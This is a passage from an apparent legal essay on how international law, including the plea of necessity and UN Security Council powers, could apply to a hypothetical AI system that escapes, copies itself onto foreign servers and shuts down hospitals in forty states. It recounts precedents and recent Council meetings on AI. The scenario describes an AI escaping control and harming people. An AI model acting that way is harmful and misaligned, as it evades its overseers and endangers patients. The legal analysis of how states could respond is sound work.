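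State practice supports Ago's position only modestly. Belgium invoked necessity to justify its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss necessity as a legal plea. Belgium invoked it again in 1999, when Yugoslavia sued it over NATO's bombing campaign, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the argument.

### A ship and a building

Even on Ago's view, the *Torrey Canyon* is a poor precedent for bombing a data centre. The tanker lay on a reef that belonged to no state, so Britain infringed Liberia's rights over a ship but did not touch its territory. It is doubtful whether this was force against Liberia. A data centre stands on State A's land and probably has people inside. The 1974 definition of aggression lists bombardment of another state's territory as an act of aggression, though it lets the Security Council decline to find aggression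 if the acts are not grave enough.

State A also still has a government, with police, engineers and control of the electricity supply, whereas the Torrey Canyon owner's salvage team had failed and no local authority could take over.

State B has gentler options, and the plea is more useful for those.

| What State B does without State A's consent | Likely breach | Whether necessity could excuse it |
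|---|---|---|
| Blocks data traffic from State A despite a trade treaty | Treaty obligation | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Remotely deletes a copy of the system, damaging nothing else | State A's sovereignty, at most | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Sends a small team to cut the data centre's power, hurting nobody | Sovereignty, and perhaps the ban on force | Perhaps, on Ago's view |
| Bombs the data centre | The ban on force, and probably the ban on aggression | Almost certainly not |

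### Stage 2: copies that have done no harm

At stage 2, State B's interest in its hospitals and power grids is plainly essential, but the peril is harder to establish because, even after an escape, the harm that may follow is a prediction. State B would need more specific evidence than experts' general fears, such as messages between copies planning to enter hospital networks, or records of the same system doing so in tests.

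Suppose State B has that evidence, and one copy of the AI is on a rented server in State C. State B should call State C first, because if State C's government can unplug the machine, there is another way to stop the AI. If State C does not answer and the copy is about to spread, State B could delete it remotely and plead necessity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts that plea for cyber operations, and Germany and the Netherlands have said that necessity can apply to such operations.

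German police did something similar to the Emotet malware in 2021. They used servers seized from criminals to distribute a file that disabled it on infected computers, including some outside Germany. No government appears to have protested. As with the *Torrey Canyon*, the owners had good reason to welcome the action.

State B would still have to be careful about what else was on the server. If deleting the copy also shut down State C's ambulance service, State B would have seriously impaired one of State C's essential interests and would probably owe compensation.

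### Stage 3: hospitals failing in forty states

Once people are dying, the peril is no longer in doubt, but State B must still prove that more deaths are coming and that its action would prevent them. If the system no longer depends on the original data centre, a plea of necessity for bombing the centre would fail on the second point, without any need to consider Article 26.

The "only way" condition is strict, but it does not require State B to let patients die. Purifying Budapest's water was an alternative to stopping the dams because it would have kept the city supplied, even though it would have cost more. Disconnecting a hospital from the internet is a similar alternative if doctors can run the wards by hand. If patients would die anyway, disconnection does not protect the interest, and State B can consider other measures.

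State B's next step would be to ask State A to cut the power. If State A refuses or its government has stopped functioning, State B might disable the system remotely, and could defend that as necessary with some confidence. That defence would be much more doubtful if State B sent a team to disconnect the system. Bombing would face the Article 26 objection even if every expert agreed it was the only option left.

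That result is uncomfortable, and a government in that position might well bomb the building anyway. The bombing would still be unlawful, even if other states kept quiet, as they did in 1967, or a court treated the emergency as an extenuating circumstance, as the International Court of Justice treated Albania's failures in the Corfu Channel case.

### When State B trains similar systems

If State B has its own AI industry, State A would argue that State B contributed to the emergency and can no longer rely on the plea. Whether this argument succeeds depends largely on how State B describes the peril.

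If the peril is one system shutting down hospitals, State B's separate projects did not cause it. State A could say that competition from State B pushed its company to cut corners, but that sounds more like an incidental contribution than a substantial one. The answer changes if State B's company supplied the model, if State B stole the system and let a copy escape, or if State B's government had joined the project and pressed for faster training. The last case resembles Hungary's request to speed up the dams.

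State B could also have contributed by failing to act, since the Court spoke of an "act or omission". If it knew about a weakness that let the copies spread through its own servers and did nothing for months, it would have helped cause the emergency.

At stage 1 State B is more likely to describe the peril broadly, as the worldwide race to build superintelligence. If State B is in that race, it has contributed to the peril about as directly as anyone can. It could also stop its own training runs, an obvious way to reduce the danger without breaking any obligation. The United States and China are the two countries best able to attack each other's data centres, but their pleas of necessity for doing so would therefore be among the weakest. A small state with no AI industry would have a much stronger claim, but Article 26 would bar it from bombing too.

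## Ebola and the Security Council: threats to the peace that are not military

A state that has suffered no armed attack may still get permission to use force from the UN Security Council. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council needs only to find a threat to the peace, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola outbreak. This route would suit an AI accident because the Council would not have to decide whether there was an attacker or who it was.

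### From a finding to sanctions and force

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has understood the term broadly for decades. At a summit in January 1992, its members declared that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. That December, civil war and famine were killing huge numbers of people in Somalia. Although Somalia had not attacked anyone, the Council found that the scale of the human tragedy there was a threat to the peace, and it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to make the delivery of aid safe.

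Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, notes that the phrase "other means of communication" in Article 41 offers some textual support for measures against digital networks. The Council could therefore order every state to disconnect servers running an escaped AI system.

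Some lawyers read Article 42 broadly enough to include cyber operations. On that reading, the Council could let a state delete copies of the system in a country that refuses to remove them. It could also authorise bombing. But the Council does not have to authorise either, or order any other measure, after it finds a threat.

### Ebola: a threat without an attacker

By September 2014 Ebola had killed more than 2,400 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177. The United States had drafted it, and 134 states sponsored it, more than for any earlier Council resolution. The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was "a threat to international peace and security" (quoted in Security Council Report).

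The verb "determine" comes from Article 39, although the Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, which contains its enforcement powers. It also warned that the outbreak could cause unrest and undo progress towards peace in the region, where Liberia and Sierra Leone had recently emerged from civil wars. The Council applied the word "threat" to the outbreak itself, although one could argue from this warning that the real threat was renewed violence.

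The Council then called on governments to lift general travel and border restrictions that were isolating the three countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them. It urged states to send field hospitals, laboratories and trained staff. It imposed no sanctions and authorised no force. American, British and French soldiers went to the region to support the medical effort, with the consent of the governments there.

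The Ebola case is a better precedent for stage 3 of the standing example than any war, because nobody sent the virus to Liberia or the AI system into the hospitals. If an epidemic can threaten the peace, it is hard to see why software that closes hospitals in forty countries could not.

Political agreement would be much harder to reach than it was on Ebola. The three West African governments had asked for international help, and resolution 2177 required little sacrifice from the powerful states. A resolution on the AI system might require State A to shut down one of its most valuable companies.

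### Weaker words for COVID-19, and a veto on climate change

On 1 July 2020, when COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people, the Council adopted resolution 2532, which described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That phrase comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes and gives the Council no power to impose sanctions or authorise force. In the resolution, the Council demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days.

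By then COVID-19 had killed roughly 200 times as many people as Ebola had when the Council called Ebola a threat, so the number of deaths does not explain the difference in wording. The Council took more than three months to agree on even the weaker text, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization. China would presumably also have resisted a finding that a disease first detected on its territory threatened the peace. The government of a country where an AI system had escaped might resist a similar finding.

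The Council could not agree on any general resolution on climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put forward a draft, sponsored by 113 states, that would have made climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report. It contained no sanctions and did not authorise force. Twelve members voted for it on 13 December, but Russia vetoed it. India, an elected member without a veto, also voted against it, and China abstained.

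Russia objected that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from other causes of conflict. India said that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country takes part, and accused rich countries of failing to keep their promises. China doubted that the Council had the expertise to deal with the subject.

Governments could raise each of these objections against a resolution on AI. The objections would be least persuasive at stage 3, when the Council would face an emergency. At stage 1, the Council would be judging a disputed scientific prediction about one company's product, and many states would reasonably ask why fifteen governments should do that for everyone else.

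### Resolution 1540: rules before anything happens

The Council has, however, acted against a danger before it caused any harm. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to helping other countries obtain nuclear technology, which he had sold through a private smuggling network. On 28 April the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. It affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and placed three kinds of duty on every state:

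- to give no support to non-state actors trying to acquire such weapons;
- to pass and enforce laws against their attempts;
- to control the relevant materials, including at borders and in exports.

These duties have no end date and apply to states that had nothing to do with Khan. Critics complained that the Council was making law for the whole world, which states normally do by treaty. Pakistan, then an elected member, was among the critics but voted for the resolution.

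In September 2025 Morocco suggested that the Council consider a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors, according to Security Council Report. That would help against terrorists who obtain a dangerous model, but copying the text of Resolution 1540 (2004) would do little about accidents. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a company that trains its system with State A's permission could argue that it falls outside the definition.

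An AI version of resolution 1540 would therefore have to cover lawful companies too. The Council might require every state to license the largest training runs, inspect data centres and report escapes. If State A then failed to supervise its company, it would breach a specific duty under the Charter, and State B would not have to prove a breach of the vaguer duty of due diligence. State B would still have no permission to use force, since resolution 1540 does not authorise force against states that neglect their duties.

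### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Brazil cautioned against treating AI too much as a security matter.

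By March 2026, the Council had adopted only one text on technology in its own right, an October 2024 statement, drafted by Switzerland, on scientific developments in general. The members recognised that science brings both promise and risks for international peace and security, and undertook to take scientific advances into account more systematically. Earlier drafts also mentioned the need to *anticipate* science's effects on peace and security and encouraged the Secretary-General to report on them. According to Security Council Report, these passages were removed during the negotiations. All fifteen members must accept such a statement, and they could not agree even to look ahead, which dealing with stage 1 would require.

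In September 2025 South Korea convened the Council's first open debate on AI, which states outside the Council could join. Speakers warned that misuse or weaponisation of AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the official summary, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Russia questioned whether AI as a general subject fell within the Council's mandate. On 31 December four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, said in their own statement that misuse of AI may worsen conflicts and pose additional threats to international peace and security. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement's careful wording reflects divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

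On 23 September 2026, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council at a meeting France convened. Sam Altman of OpenAI told members that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and called for common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of its members could contain alone (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

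Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered the July intrusion, told the Council, "We were attacked by AI." He used "attacked" as computer security experts do, for any hostile intrusion. Nobody seems to have suggested that the United States or anyone else had committed an armed attack.

The governments were more cautious than the people briefing them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. France wanted an international framework, and Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. The day before, President Trump had told the General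 Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, when Latvia convened an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and for independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). India warned about terrorists and other non-state actors misusing AI (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026).

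When governments have linked AI to threats to the peace, they have mostly meant misuse in war or by terrorists. The warnings about losing control of AI came mainly from the invited experts and executives. No member appears to have proposed an Article 39 finding about AI or put a draft resolution on it to a vote. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before Altman and Amodei spoke, calls the implications of AI for such findings "underdeveloped". It also says the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body or agenda item on AI.

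States have been just as cautious about cyberattacks. Albania, for example, wrote to the Council in 2022 that it had broken off relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government's computers. Security Council Report finds that few such letters invoke Article 39, and that none of its examples, including Albania's, claims an armed attack. If governments are this cautious when they blame a hostile state, they may well be cautious about a private company's accident too.

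### The legal limits of a finding

The best-known judicial ruling on how much freedom the Council has came in the criminal case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians. In 1993 the Council had created a tribunal to try crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, and Tadić argued that the Council had no power to set up a court.

In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges held that they could consider his argument, then rejected it. They called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but said the Council's discretion was not "totally unfettered", because a finding must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. They also upheld the Council's choice of remedy, since Article 41 only gives examples of what the Council may do and does not rule out creating a court.

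Under this test the Council could probably find a threat to the peace at any stage of the standing example. Resolution 1540 treats a danger that may never occur as a threat to the peace, and at stage 1 the Council could cite warnings from serious experts. Its case would be weaker if it had no evidence of danger and its members simply wanted to ruin a competitor.

State A might object that regulating its own companies is an internal matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

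The limits are also hard to enforce. The judges could examine Tadić's objection only because he was a defendant in a court that the Council had created. No court has a general power to strike down the Council's decisions, so State A might not find a court that could hear its complaint.

### The veto

Politics constrains the Security Council much more than law does. The United States and China, which dominate AI development, both have a veto. If a dangerous AI system were in California, the United States could block even a finding that it threatened the peace.

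A permanent member might still accept a resolution modelled on the Ebola one. At stage 3 its own hospitals would be failing, and it would want other governments to remove copies of the system from servers on their territory. The Council could identify the escaped system as the threat, without blaming any government, and order every state to disconnect it. The state where the system was built could vote for that without admitting fault, but it would be very unlikely to vote for foreign air strikes on its own territory.

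The Council could more easily authorise force against a small state that hosted a data centre and had no permanent member to protect it. That would be unfair, because the most powerful AI companies are mostly in countries that a veto would protect.

### What the General Assembly could do

Since 2022 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, has held a debate within ten working days of each Security Council veto. The state that cast the veto can explain itself there, but it would have to do so while other countries' hospitals were failing.

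The Assembly can also recommend action under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting, any nine of its fifteen members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no veto applies. The Council did this after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued fighting.

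Uniting for Peace would probably not give State B a legal basis for bombing the data centre. The resolution says the General Assembly may recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but does not mention force in response to a threat to the peace, the category that best fits an AI accident. Besides, the Assembly can only recommend, and most lawyers doubt that a recommendation could make otherwise unlawful force lawful.

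Gentler recommendations could still be valuable. The Assembly could urge states to stop selling chips to the company, or ask the International Court of Justice whether a state's duty of care extends to AI developers, as it asked the Court about climate change. It could also ask the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs to examine the escaped system. That would give other governments better evidence than the word of State A, which says the copies are harmless, or State B, which says they are about to attack power grids.

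### What a finding would change for State B

If the Council found that the system threatened the peace, that would not mean an armed attack had occurred. Nobody thought that resolution 2177 gave Liberia's neighbours a right to use force against it. State B's options would depend on what else the Council decided.

| What the Council does | What changes for State B |
|---|---|
| Finds a threat to the peace but orders nothing | It has better evidence of the danger, but no new right to use force |
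| Orders State A to shut the system down | If State A refuses, it breaks the Charter, and State B has a stronger case for pressure short of force |
| Recognises the right of self-defence in its resolution | It has political support, but must still show an armed attack |
| Authorises force | It may use force within the terms of the authorisation and does not need Article 51 |
| Takes measures that stop the danger | Any right of self-defence it had gives way to those measures |

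The Council can explicitly call an event an armed attack. In August 1990, in the resolution that imposed sanctions on Iraq, it affirmed the right of self-defence in response to "the armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait". It did not use the term after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Security Council would struggle to call an AI accident an armed attack. Britain, France and the United States accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are grave enough, but France adds that a state must be behind it, directly or indirectly. Russia says that states have not agreed on when malicious computer activity counts as an armed attack, and China urges prudence. At least one permanent member would therefore have to give up its stated position for a resolution to call stage 3 an armed attack.

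Going to the Council could weaken State B's claim. If the Council called the event an accident and sent inspectors, State B would find it hard to argue later that it had been under armed attack and had no choice but to bomb. The Council could also condemn the strike, as it condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor.

A Council finding would help State B more with a plea of necessity, because it would be good evidence of a grave and imminent peril. State B could cite it to defend deleting a copy of the system from a foreign server. But the plea also requires that State B have no other way to protect itself, and a Council that had just recognised the danger might be willing to order the server's owner to switch off the copy.
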